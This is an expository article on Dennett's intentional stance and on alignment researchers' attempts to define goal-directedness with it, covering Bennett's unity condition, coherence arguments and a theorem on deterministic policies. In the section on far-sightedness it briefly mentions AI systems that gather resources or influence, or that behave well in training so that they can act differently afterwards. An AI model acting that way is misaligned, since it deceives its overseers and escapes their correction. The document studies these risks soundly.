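# The intentional stance as a basis for goal-directedness

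## The three stances and the definition of goal-directedness built on them

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor attributes beliefs and desires to it, then expects it to do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, set out the method in 1971 and went on to build a theory of belief on it. Researchers on AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them) later drew on the stance to define goal-directedness. On their definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanism does. Most of the difficulty with this definition is in deciding what makes one explanation better than another.

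### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The main example in Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. If he knows the program, he can work out the computer's reply to any move by following the instructions by hand. Dennett calls this the design stance. The predictor divides the machine into parts and assumes that each part does its job. The parts can be as large as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, smaller ones such as multipliers and dividers, or as small as transistors and switches. A prediction at any of these levels comes true as long as nothing breaks. People take the design stance towards machines all the time, usually without knowing much about the design. Dennett notes in *True Believers* (1981) that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether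 it runs on a spring or a battery.

From the physical stance, the predictor ignores the machine's functions and applies the laws of nature to its actual physical state. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the input energies through the circuits until type struck paper. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be pointless to attempt because there would be too many variables for anyone to handle. The physical stance is useful mainly when things go wrong, because the predictor can foresee a malfunction only from this stance. For example, the predictor can foresee that the computer will not answer if it has flood water in it.

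Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good, so that the machine does what is rational. The predictor asks what the most rational thing for the computer to do is, given certain goals, constraints and information. In chess, the goals are checkmate, winning pieces and defence, with some weighting among them, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information includes where the pieces stand and possibly facts about the opponent, such as a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Dennett thought it a small step to call the information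 "beliefs" and the goals "desires".

Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. The predictor may be wrong about the machine's goals or information. Several moves may be equally good, or the predictor may be a weaker player than the machine and miss the move it will find. The program may also have a flaw, which the predictor cannot anticipate while assuming that it has none. Dennett defended the method because it gave the right answer often enough to be useful with machines for which no other method was manageable. He regarded the choice between stances as a practical one. The same person can, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

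### The thermostat, and what it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett called the chess computer an intentional system, meaning only that people can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He set aside whether it really had any. He also held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that having beliefs requires nothing more. He returned to the theory in later work, including the handbook chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

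Dennett's extreme example of a lectern shows why "voluminously" matters in that formula. A lecturer could treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will not move would always come true. Dennett refuses to count the lectern because everybody already knew it would stay put, and the lecturer chose the beliefs and desires to fit. True predictions are not enough, because the stance must also let people predict things they could not already predict. Dennett's account therefore implies a comparison with other ways of predicting, though he does not spell it out.

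A thermostat barely qualifies as an intentional system. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett calls it as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment, and he asks how much content the ascription has. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its half-dozen "beliefs" amount to believing that something is too much one way or too much the other, and that in one of those cases it should do a certain thing. If an engineer attached the same device to other inputs and outputs, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change.

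Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear through which people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except controlling room temperature, and harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything else. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real belief begins. The plain thermostat, the household robot and the human being differ in degree, though enormously, which fits the view that goal-directedness also comes in degrees.

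### From belief to goal-directedness

Dennett's subject was belief and what it takes to have one, and he did not define goal-directedness. The phrase "goal-directed computer" occurs in the 1971 paper, but only in a remark that describing the computer's goals requires the same vocabulary as describing desires.

The definition that alignment researchers use adapts Dennett's thesis to goals instead of beliefs. It also treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, whereas Dennett asked whether or not a system is a true believer. Its only test is the comparison he used to rule out the lectern as a believer. Explaining the behaviour by a goal has to work better than explaining it mechanically, by the rule or process behind it, with no mention of a goal. The physicist Max Tegmark had come close to this in *Life 3.0* (2017), where he called behaviour goal-oriented if its effects explain it more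 easily than its causes do. For example, the simplest explanation of a football's flight after the kick is Newton's laws, while the simplest explanation of the player's behaviour is that she wanted her team to score.

The motivation for such a definition came from arguments about the risks of advanced AI, nearly all of which depend on goals. In the familiar scenarios, a powerful system pursues the wrong goal, or many systems together optimise for things nobody wants. The proposed remedies are to teach the system the right goals, keep it open to correction, or build AI without far-reaching goals. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had argued that this last option deserved more attention because nothing forces a capable system to be goal-directed. But he relied on what he called fuzzy intuitions about what the term meant. Without a more precise definition, nobody can tell whether a proposed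 alternative is less goal-directed or just has a goal that is harder to see.

Dennett's account also had a practical appeal here, because it works from behaviour and doesn't need a theory of what goes on inside the system. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay from a research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends it as the best available starting point for a rigorous account of agency. The essay also proposes that researchers stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents" and instead argue about how much sense it makes to consider a particular system an agent, based on the information they have.

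### Policy, utility function, prior

Three technical terms recur in every attempt to make the definition exact.

A policy specifies what a system does, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of inputs. It covers far more cases than anyone observes. Suppose a thermostat takes ten readings, each either "too cold" or "warm enough". Its policy specifies a response to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of readings, but a person who watches one run sees its response to only one of them.

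A utility function is the usual formal representation of a goal. It assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each history of states, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. A simple utility function for the thermostat would assign 1 to every minute in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 to every other minute. An agent that is unsure how its actions will turn out calculates the expected utility of each action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

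A prior is the probability that an observer gives a hypothesis before seeing any behaviour. Suppose one hypothesis is that the thermostat aims at a steady temperature, and another is that it runs on a timetable unrelated to temperature. An observer at first thinks the timetable four times as likely, then sees the device switch five times, each time as the temperature hypothesis predicts. If the timetable would have matched each prediction by chance half the time, the five observations favour the temperature hypothesis by 2⁵, or 32, to 1. The odds go from 4 to 1 against that hypothesis to 8 to 1 in its favour. An observer who started out more confident in the timetable would need to watch for longer to reach the same odds.

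A goal explanation derives a policy from a utility function and some beliefs. A mechanical explanation gives the policy directly, or gives a process that computes it. Since both kinds predict the system's behaviour, an observer can compare the best explanation of each kind. The system is goal-directed to the extent that the best goal explanation is better than the best mechanical one. The existence of a goal explanation is not enough to make a system goal-directed, because for any behaviour one can write down a utility function which that behaviour maximises.

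### Five tests for a definition

In 2021, alignment researchers reviewed the literature on goal-directedness and collected what people inside and outside the field seemed to expect of the concept. They turned these expectations into five tests and applied them to several definitions, including the intentional stance. They did not claim that every test was correct. They treated intuitions about a philosophical definition somewhat like data for a theory. The definition should agree with the intuitions in clear cases and depart from them only for a good reason.

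The intentional stance did worst on the question of what goals are. The reviewers required that a definition not accept every possible utility function as a goal. It may restrict the set or build goals from something else, such as the concepts the system itself uses. Dennett does neither and relies on the ordinary notion of a desire, which works well enough for predicting a neighbour but gives no guidance about a system whose "desires" nobody has a word for.

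The intentional stance did best on explainability. This test requires a definition to provide a way of explaining systems by their goals, and the advantage of these explanations over mechanical ones should grow as systems become more goal-directed. The intentional stance could hardly fail, since it consists of explaining behaviour by goals. It is doubtful how much passing counts in its favour, because the test has nearly the same content as the definition.

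A goal-directed system should also adapt when its surroundings change, pursuing the same goal by other means. The reviewers found almost nobody who disputed this (given some minimum of competence), and they judged that the intentional stance accounts for it well. They based this on Dennett's discussion of an improved thermostat. He argues that a device with rich enough senses, put in a new environment, will respond to the difference and settle into a state in which it works there too. Dennett reasons about what such a device would have to be like and does not report having tested one. His argument also gives little reason to expect adaptation from a plain thermostat, which has almost no senses with which to notice a change.

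Philosophers and neuroscientists are generally content to call a system goal-directed even if it cares only about the next few seconds. Writers on AI risk usually expect it to be far-sighted as well, so the reviewers included a test that the timescale of a system's goals should increase with its goal-directedness. This expectation arises because the risks they describe mostly play out over long periods. A system that gathers resources or influence because they help with almost any goal has to value what it can do with them later. One that behaves well during training so that it can act differently afterwards is giving up something now for a return after training ends. Optimising an imperfect measure, which can make it diverge from what it was meant to track, also becomes catastrophic mainly over long periods. For the same reason, several designs proposed as alternatives to goal-directed AI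 are deliberately short-sighted. Some would serve only a human supervisor's immediate preferences, and others would have only enough resources to consider short-term consequences.

The reviewers found little in Dennett about far-sightedness and did not hold this against him. The intentional stance can express far-sightedness. In one of his examples, a chess computer declines to take a knight because it "knows" that it would later lose a rook. A predictor who assumed the machine considered only the present move would wrongly expect it to take the knight, so how far ahead the machine looks affects what the stance predicts. But the stance does not rank systems by far-sightedness. A machine that looks one move ahead with perfect consistency may be as predictable from its goal as one that looks ahead twenty. That seems the right result for a general concept of goal-directedness. How far ahead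 a system looks greatly affects how dangerous it is, but it is probably cleaner to treat this as a fact about which goal the system has than as part of what it means to have a goal.

The last test concerns competence, which the reviewers divided into ideal accomplishment and efficiency. Ideal accomplishment is how well a system can achieve its goal across many circumstances, such as beating a wide range of opponents at chess. Efficiency is how directly or quickly it moves towards the goal. The reviewers held that goal-directedness should require only enough ideal accomplishment to make the goal apparent, and should increase with efficiency. The intentional stance meets both requirements. A weak chess player and a strong one both want to win, and on the reviewers' reading of Dennett, they differ in their beliefs about the board. The stance also accounts for efficiency, because someone taking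 it predicts what a system will do by assuming it acts as an ideally rational agent would, and the more directly a system pursues its goal, the closer it comes to that ideal.

One objection to this approach was that researchers should look for a definition on which the arguments about AI risk make sense, rather than start from a collection of intuitions. If no such definition exists, that would count against the arguments. Shah made a similar objection and doubted that a definition based on explainability would help anyone understand much about risk. The reviewers replied that it is very hard to show directly that no suitable concept exists. They preferred to make precise the cluster of ideas that people already had in mind and then check whether the arguments held, though they admitted that this was a bet.

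### What "better explained" leaves open

The reviewers' main complaint was that Dennett never made the comparison between explanations precise. "Better explained" might refer to accuracy, to the amount of computation needed to make a prediction, or to some mixture of the two. Using the phrase loosely is dangerous because people take the intentional stance so readily. Users of ELIZA, a simple program that turned their typed remarks into questions, became attached to it very quickly. Making the phrase precise involves several decisions, and the examples of the chess computer and the thermostat show that each decision can change whether a system counts as goal-directed.

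The definition depends on which goals an explanation may cite. If "make exactly the moves that this machine makes" is a goal, then every machine pursues one flawlessly. The definition also depends on how accuracy is scored. Dennett observes that in a typical chess position only a few of the many legal moves, perhaps half a dozen, are worth considering, and the intentional stance often can't narrow the prediction any further. That is far more accurate than a blind guess but far less accurate than running the program. Finally, it matters how many errors an explanation can survive, for example if a program plays forty sensible moves and then gives away its queen for nothing. In the 1971 paper, Dennett describes a predictor who makes more and more exceptions for a creature's lapses until he is no longer assuming rationality and has adopted the design stance. Dennett does not say how many lapses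 this takes.

The definition also needs a way to measure simplicity. "It wants to win at chess" is a short explanation for someone who knows chess, but for anyone else it must include the rules, which makes it much longer. A short explanation may also be hard to use, since finding the best move from the rules and the goal alone takes an enormous amount of calculation.

The definition also leaves open which mechanical explanation the goal explanation has to beat. "It wants to win" is a much better explanation than a list of the computer's transistors, but it may well be a worse one than the program's own instructions. The design stance cannot simply serve as the mechanical explanation, because Dennett is explicit that its predictions depend on what the parts are *for*, which already brings in purposes. A mechanical explanation with no goal in it would have to contain less than a design in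 his sense, and the definition does not specify how much less.

Finally, whether the intentional stance is better may depend on who uses it. Thinking of the thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees helps a householder who doesn't understand machinery, but a heating engineer who understands the circuit learns nothing from it. If both of their answers count, the thermostat is goal-directed for the householder and not for the engineer. Dennett, at least by 1981, did not want belief to depend on the observer in that way.

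## How ascribing beliefs and goals yields predictions

To predict what a system will do from a goal such as winning, a predictor also needs assumptions about what the system believes and how well it reasons. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives a procedure for this. The predictor first works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to desire on the same grounds, and finally what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

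### What the system ought to believe and want

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. The rule is limited to interests because people ignore most of what they could notice. Dennett could easily work out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, but he has no belief about it because he doesn't care. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a group discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. Those who care about AI and not football will form beliefs about the conversation but few about the match. When something does matter to people and they have had the chance to learn it, the rule leads us to expect that they know it. Hardly anyone would believe a man who watched somebody load a gun and then said he didn't know it was loaded.

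The rule ascribes slightly too much, since people forget things, and it ascribes no false beliefs. Dennett treats each false belief as an exception with its own history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool reached that belief from two true ones, that he seems to see a snake there and that he is sitting less than a yard away. Dennett suggests that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs, but he doubts that people could agree on how to count beliefs, so the figure is only an impression.

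The predictor first ascribes basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to these. For example, someone who wants to be warm and believes the boiler has broken will want a plumber. The predictor can usually ascribe a very specific desire, such as a diner's desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, only if the person puts it into words.

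Ascribing beliefs and desires is circular, because a system's desires determine which truths are relevant enough for it to believe, and its beliefs determine which means are worth desiring. Dennett accepted this circularity in 1971. He held that only the system's survival needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed tie the ascriptions to anything outside the circle. He imagined travellers who find strange creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection shaped the creatures, the travellers can work out what endangers and sustains them, and then which goals and information would help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can then start predicting the creatures' behaviour without assuming that they share any human tastes. A machine has no survival needs, but its designers' purposes can be used instead, provided the machine does what they intended.

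The last step requires assuming that the system is rational. At first, the predictor supposes that the system believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, then lowers this estimate of its rationality as evidence comes in. Without some such assumption, the ascribed beliefs would be useless for prediction, because the system might do something utterly stupid despite them. In practice, only the few implications relevant to the choice at hand matter.

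### One telephone call

In Dennett's everyday example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen, and an observer hears only her side of the call. Somebody is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The observer predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

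Dennett doesn't spell out the steps, but they are easy to supply. The caller, presumably her husband, has just heard the request, so he believes she wants wine. He has lived in the area long enough to know the way home and where to buy a bottle. He wants to arrive unhurt, and he wants the evening to go well because he has invited his boss. A rational person with these beliefs and desires drives to a shop, buys the wine and drives home. If the line had gone dead before she mentioned wine, the observer would ascribe the same desires but not the belief that she wants wine, and so would not expect him to bring a bottle.

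*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes goals' capacity to combine with knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. One of its examples is a runner training for the Boston marathon who wants to avoid injury. When the runner learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, we expect the runner to add stretching to the training routine, even though the goal has not changed.

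Combining two goals is harder than adding a belief. The same paper points out that combining the rational behaviours for each goal does not in general produce rational behaviour for both. A mouse from Dennett's 1971 paper can illustrate this. It sees a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at another on its right, and anyone would predict that it goes right, which gets it the cheese and keeps it away from the cat. If the cat were beside the cheese, a mouse that cared only about cheese would approach, and one that cared only about avoiding the cat would run. A mixture of the two, such as going halfway and stopping, could leave the mouse both hungry and in danger. The predictor therefore has to weigh the goals against each other before working out the action.

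Suppose Mrs Gardner's husband arrives without the wine. Most people would guess that he misheard her or that the shop had closed, not that he is irrational. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, people generally first revise what they think the other person knew or how much he cared about each goal, and only later question his rationality. This is reasonable when the person has long shown good sense. But a predictor who can always revise the beliefs afterwards can fit almost any behaviour, so only predictions made in advance count in the method's favour.

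### Outcomes without moves

The observer in the kitchen doesn't know which shop the husband will use or which road he will take. Dennett compares the observer with a Martian physicist who predicts the same arrival by calculating the motion of everything involved. The Martian must account for the car slowing at an intersection five miles from the house, which avoids a collision. The human observer can leave out such details because a driver who wants to get home will brake for whatever is in the way.

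This is why the stance often predicts an outcome better than the actions that lead to it. Dennett admits that it can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases and sales, though it may justify great confidence that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. Similarly, an amateur playing a grandmaster can be nearly certain he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. If each player has about thirty legal moves at every turn and the game lasts forty moves a side, there are 30⁸⁰ possible games, or roughly 10¹¹⁸. The amateur only has to predict whether the game will be a win, a draw or a loss.

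He makes this prediction by skipping the last step of Dennett's procedure. That step would require him to find the grandmaster's best move, and if he could do that reliably, he would be about as strong a player himself. Instead, he assumes that the grandmaster will find some way to win. His prediction therefore depends on how competent he judges the grandmaster to be, as well as on the goal. If two grandmasters are equally matched, knowing that both want to win doesn't help him predict which of them will.

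A forecast of only the outcome also leaves out how the agent will reach it. Someone laying the table for dinner doesn't need to know that, but a player who has to answer the next move does, as does anyone who cares what happens along the way.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) describes the same feature in physical terms. In goal-directed behaviour, many different starting states lead to one result, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. If the ball could have started in any of a thousand places, its final position no longer contains the roughly ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024) needed to identify where it started. The paper equates this loss with a fall in the entropy of part of a larger system, and argues that the information has to pass to something outside the agent. Because the starting states converge, someone predicting the result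 hardly needs to know the starting position. But a marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and we can predict this without ascribing a desire to it.

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* avoids this difficulty by defining goal-oriented behaviour comparatively, as behaviour more easily explained by its effects than by its causes. Gravity and the shape of the bowl easily explain the marble's motion, including its position at each moment on the way down. Tegmark contrasts such cases with a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is explained most economically by a goal of hitting the target. He adds that a person being chased by one would probably not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. "Effect" has to mean the result that the movements tend to bring about, not what actually happens, because a missile that misses was still chasing its target.

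### Inferring the goal from the movement

Dennett's procedure runs from goals to actions, but people also reason in the other direction. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built a mathematical model of this and compared it with human judgements. Their model assumes that an agent plans approximately rationally, which makes some paths more probable than others for each goal it might have. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities round:

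P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a figure could be heading for either of two doors, and an observer at first thinks them equally likely. If a figure heading for the left door steps left with probability 0.8, and one heading for the right door steps left with probability 0.2, then two steps to the left make the left door 16 times as likely as the right.

In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged what their goals were. The researchers compared several inverse-planning models and a simpler rule that used only the latest movement. In one model, the figure kept a single goal throughout, while in others it could change goals or pursue subgoals. The inverse-planning models matched people's judgements closely, but which assumption about goals worked best depended on the task.

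These experiments support the claim that observers infer goals roughly as if they were inverting a model of a rational planner. The experiments could not show that the figures had goals. The figures were animations on a screen, and the best way to predict their next movements was to check the animation file.

Dennett supports the claim that the stance predicts real behaviour mainly by pointing to its everyday success. For example, people design better traps by asking what the animal knows and wants. He also describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best path to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. The remedy was to make another, better path more obvious to the lightning. The advice was sound, which shows that a useful prediction is only weak evidence that something has beliefs or goals.

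### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett admired Dennett's work but thought it needed a rule for when ascribing goals is legitimate. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett (1983) starts from the form of a goal explanation, in which an animal performs an action whenever it has the information that the action would bring it food. The condition about information is essential because if an experimenter fed an animal only when it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, the animal would not do so unless it had some way of finding out that this would bring it food.

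Each time the animal gets food, there is also a mechanical explanation in terms of its body. Mechanical explanations use more basic principles that apply more widely, so Bennett asks why we should not always prefer them. He answers that a goal explanation is justified only if it brings together cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. He calls this the unity condition.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett explains that the thermostat fails this test. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. The second explanation covers the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett concludes that the goal explanation is false, though it may be instructive for philosophers. He still thinks the thermostat is a better illustration than the philosopher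 Ned Block's vending machine, which sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another. Block had compared the second state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything because it "thinks" this will bring it a nickel, so it lacks even the outline of a goal explanation.

Bennett uses "a single mechanical generalisation" to mean a rule that links one kind of sensory input to one kind of motor output, with perhaps a few adjustable quantities in each. If a fly's nearness triggers a chameleon's tongue and the fly's position sets the direction, one such rule covers every catch, and Bennett expects thoughtful people to stop attributing a desire to eat to the chameleon. No such rule covers an animal that runs, digs, swims or keeps still to get food, in response to all sorts of sights, smells and sounds. In each episode the animal had evidence of a way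 to get food, and no description of the stimuli or the muscles captures that shared feature. Explaining the behaviour by a goal then supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which forecasts the outcome without specifying the movements. By the same reasoning, Tegmark's missile has no goal if it only steers towards heat.

Bennett also describes how to test for the difference. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. Observers should look for cases where the animal has other evidence of a leopard or needs a different movement to escape, and give it a chance to learn what works. If it still avoids leopards when the rule about the smell fails or doesn't apply, that helps to justify ascribing the goal of avoiding them.

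Donald Davidson read the condition as implying that a creature could lose its claim to beliefs and desires because somebody discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, whoever knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition would deny goals to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepted this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. If many different cues set off the movement, he thought that variety was enough to satisfy the condition.

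Bennett allows that two or three mechanisms might also beat a goal explanation and that thousands would not, but there are many intermediate cases, so the boundary is still blurred. He also doesn't say how to count mechanisms, which is easier for a thermostat than for a computer program. A program might be one mechanism or a great many, depending on how finely one divides it.

### Unity and predictive gain

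Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance added no power to predict its behavior. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* interprets him as requiring that the stance be necessary for reliable and voluminous prediction. But whether a predictor needs the stance depends on what the predictor knows. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) counts ignorance of the chemical explanation among the possible reasons for using a goal explanation, and notes that Dennett sometimes falls back on this reason. Bennett prefers to justify goal explanations by their unity. By that criterion, the thermostat is classified the same way for a householder who has never heard of the 66-degree rule as for the engineer who set it.

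Dennett and Bennett are closer on other points. Dennett imagines a Martian physicist who predicts every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. The Martian would still miss that countless other movements, made by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Bennett says that nobody has put this kind of point better than Dennett, and complains only that Dennett never made it a condition for ascribing beliefs and desires.

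The test of predictive gain and the unity condition yield different results for a device governed by a simple rule that nobody has found. Its users may predict it far better by ascribing a goal to it than by any other means they have, so it passes the test of predictive gain until someone discovers the rule, but it never satisfies the unity condition. Bennett's verdict seems better for a definition of goal-directedness, since the device behaves the same way before and after the discovery. However, people applying the condition to an unfamiliar system may be unable to tell whether such a rule exists.

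## What may count as a goal

Dennett's lecturer could ascribe to a lectern the goal of staying put, which is short, concerns the world, and is much the same as the goal of a protester at a sit-in. But the lecturer could equally have said that the lectern wants to be near the speaker, or that it wants to leave and believes the doors are locked. A lectern can do only one thing, so every goal fits its behaviour when combined with suitable beliefs. Dennett excludes the lectern by requiring that ascribing goals improve prediction, but this leaves open whether some goals should be excluded before anyone compares predictions. The problem remains for a system that can do many things, because even if most goals fit its behaviour badly, at least one always fits perfectly.

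### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah showed this in reply to an argument then common in AI alignment, that decision theory theorems explain why a very capable AI would pursue goals. The best known of these theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026) states it for an agent choosing among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not be circular. Its preferences also must not reverse abruptly when the probabilities change slightly, and mixing a third lottery into both options in the same proportion must not change which one it prefers. If the agent meets these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does.

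The practical argument for such conditions is that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one he prefers. Starting with an apple, he pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. He has an apple again but has lost three pence. According to this argument, competition or training should weed out such behaviour and leave agents that maximise expected utility.

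Shah replied that everything maximises the expectation of some utility function, so doing it is no achievement. His example was a robot that just twitches. One utility function assigns 1 to exactly what the robot did and 0 to anything else it might have done. The robot gets the highest possible score on this function, but nobody would say that it was trying to achieve anything. The same method works for the trader if the function assigns 1 to the history in which he goes round the circle and pays three pence. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from the research group AI Impacts, notes that others had made this observation before Shah. Shah used it to argue that the theorems don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

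There are two versions of the construction, and the difference matters for a definition based on policies. In one, which appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the utility function ranks the history that actually occurred above every other. For a thermostat that takes ten readings, this explains its response to one sequence and leaves its responses to the other 1,023 unexplained. The other version pays for doing whatever the system would do in each situation:

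U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

This covers all 1,024 sequences. In discussion, Shah granted that the condition of maximising expected utility rules out some behaviour once we specify how a system would behave in circumstances that never arise, though he thought this changed little. He may have conceded too much, because the second version fits the full policy as easily as the first fits a single run, as long as the utility function can depend on both inputs and outputs.

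The trader looks irrational if his utility depends only on what he holds at the end and more money is better. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, compares such preferences over states of the world with preferences over whole sequences of states. Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it. He argued that, with either kind of preference, the theorems have substantial implications for real behaviour only after someone has limited the preferences to things that humans consider relevant. At that point he preferred to talk explicitly about goal-directedness, so that the mathematics doesn't hide the human judgement involved. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the general argument.

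An even simpler way to make everything an agent is to use a constant utility function. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which defines an agent as something that responds rationally to a given utility function, considers this case. If every outcome has the same utility, every action is a best action, so anything qualifies as an agent. Such a description never makes a false prediction, because it makes no substantive prediction. Shah's function, by contrast, yields a complete prediction, but only for someone who already knows the behaviour and has written it into the function.

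### Every deterministic policy has a goal

A constant utility function is easy to dismiss as a goal because every policy maximises it. A stricter requirement is that the goal, together with some beliefs, should single out the behaviour, so that no other behaviour would serve the goal as well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) investigated how many systems meet this requirement in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and gave the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

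McGregor and colleagues describe a system as a transducer, which is a rule for responding step by step. At each step, the transducer gives a probability for every possible output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, which governs all later steps. A policy is a transducer that receives sensor readings and produces actions. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, so their results don't depend on the observer having too little data.

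The other half of the framework is the teleo-environment, a transducer that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system cannot see. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success, so successes after the first make no difference. If a system's policy is optimal, an observer may consistently treat the system as an ideally rational agent that believes it is in that teleo-environment and wants success there. The system's real surroundings may be entirely different, since the teleo-environment describes only what the observer takes the system to believe and want.

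Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, if only one in which success is impossible. The main theorem is that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

One half of the proof shows that a policy with any randomness can't be the only best policy. Suppose a thermostat tosses a fair coin to decide whether to start with the boiler on, and otherwise behaves predictably. In any environment, its chance of success is the average of the chances for two other thermostats, one that always starts with the boiler on and one that always starts with it off. One of these must do at least as well as the average, so the coin-tossing thermostat can't be the only best policy. McGregor and colleagues show that any policy with some randomness can be split into others in this way.

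For the other half, they construct an environment for each deterministic policy. The environment returns random readings, and as long as the system follows the policy, success occurs with probability 3/4 at every step. After the first departure, success never occurs again. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of n failures in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A system that departs from the policy might do so before it has had any success. If it is sure to depart at the third step, its chance of never succeeding is (1/4)³, or 1/64. Any other departure, however late or unlikely, also leaves some chance of never succeeding, so only the prescribed policy is optimal.

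This attributes strange beliefs to an ordinary thermostat. It is said to believe that its readings are random and have nothing to do with the boiler, and that switching the boiler the wrong way even once will make success impossible. It is also said to want to succeed. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room only when it is already warm, can be explained equally well in the same way.

McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It shows that the only special feature behaviour needs in order to be uniquely optimal for something is determinism. Observing that feature doesn't reveal whether a system is an agent, since a falling stone is just as predictable. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't mathematically surprising, and it doesn't prove that every behavioural test must fail. An observer who thinks some goals and beliefs are more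 probable than others can still prefer one explanation, but the preference has to come from those probabilities or from some restriction, because optimality alone doesn't favour any explanation.

Consistency over time does not provide one either. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, then after the next action and reading, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the ascribed beliefs also change as if success had not yet occurred, even when it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. In their example, an agent's first step probably leads to success and to a place X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise the agent ends up in a place Y without having succeeded, and there it needs action B. It can't tell the two places apart. Even if X has probability 0.9, the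 agent should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer can therefore keep ascribing the same goal while the ascribed beliefs evolve sensibly, but the thermostat's odd beliefs evolve just as sensibly.

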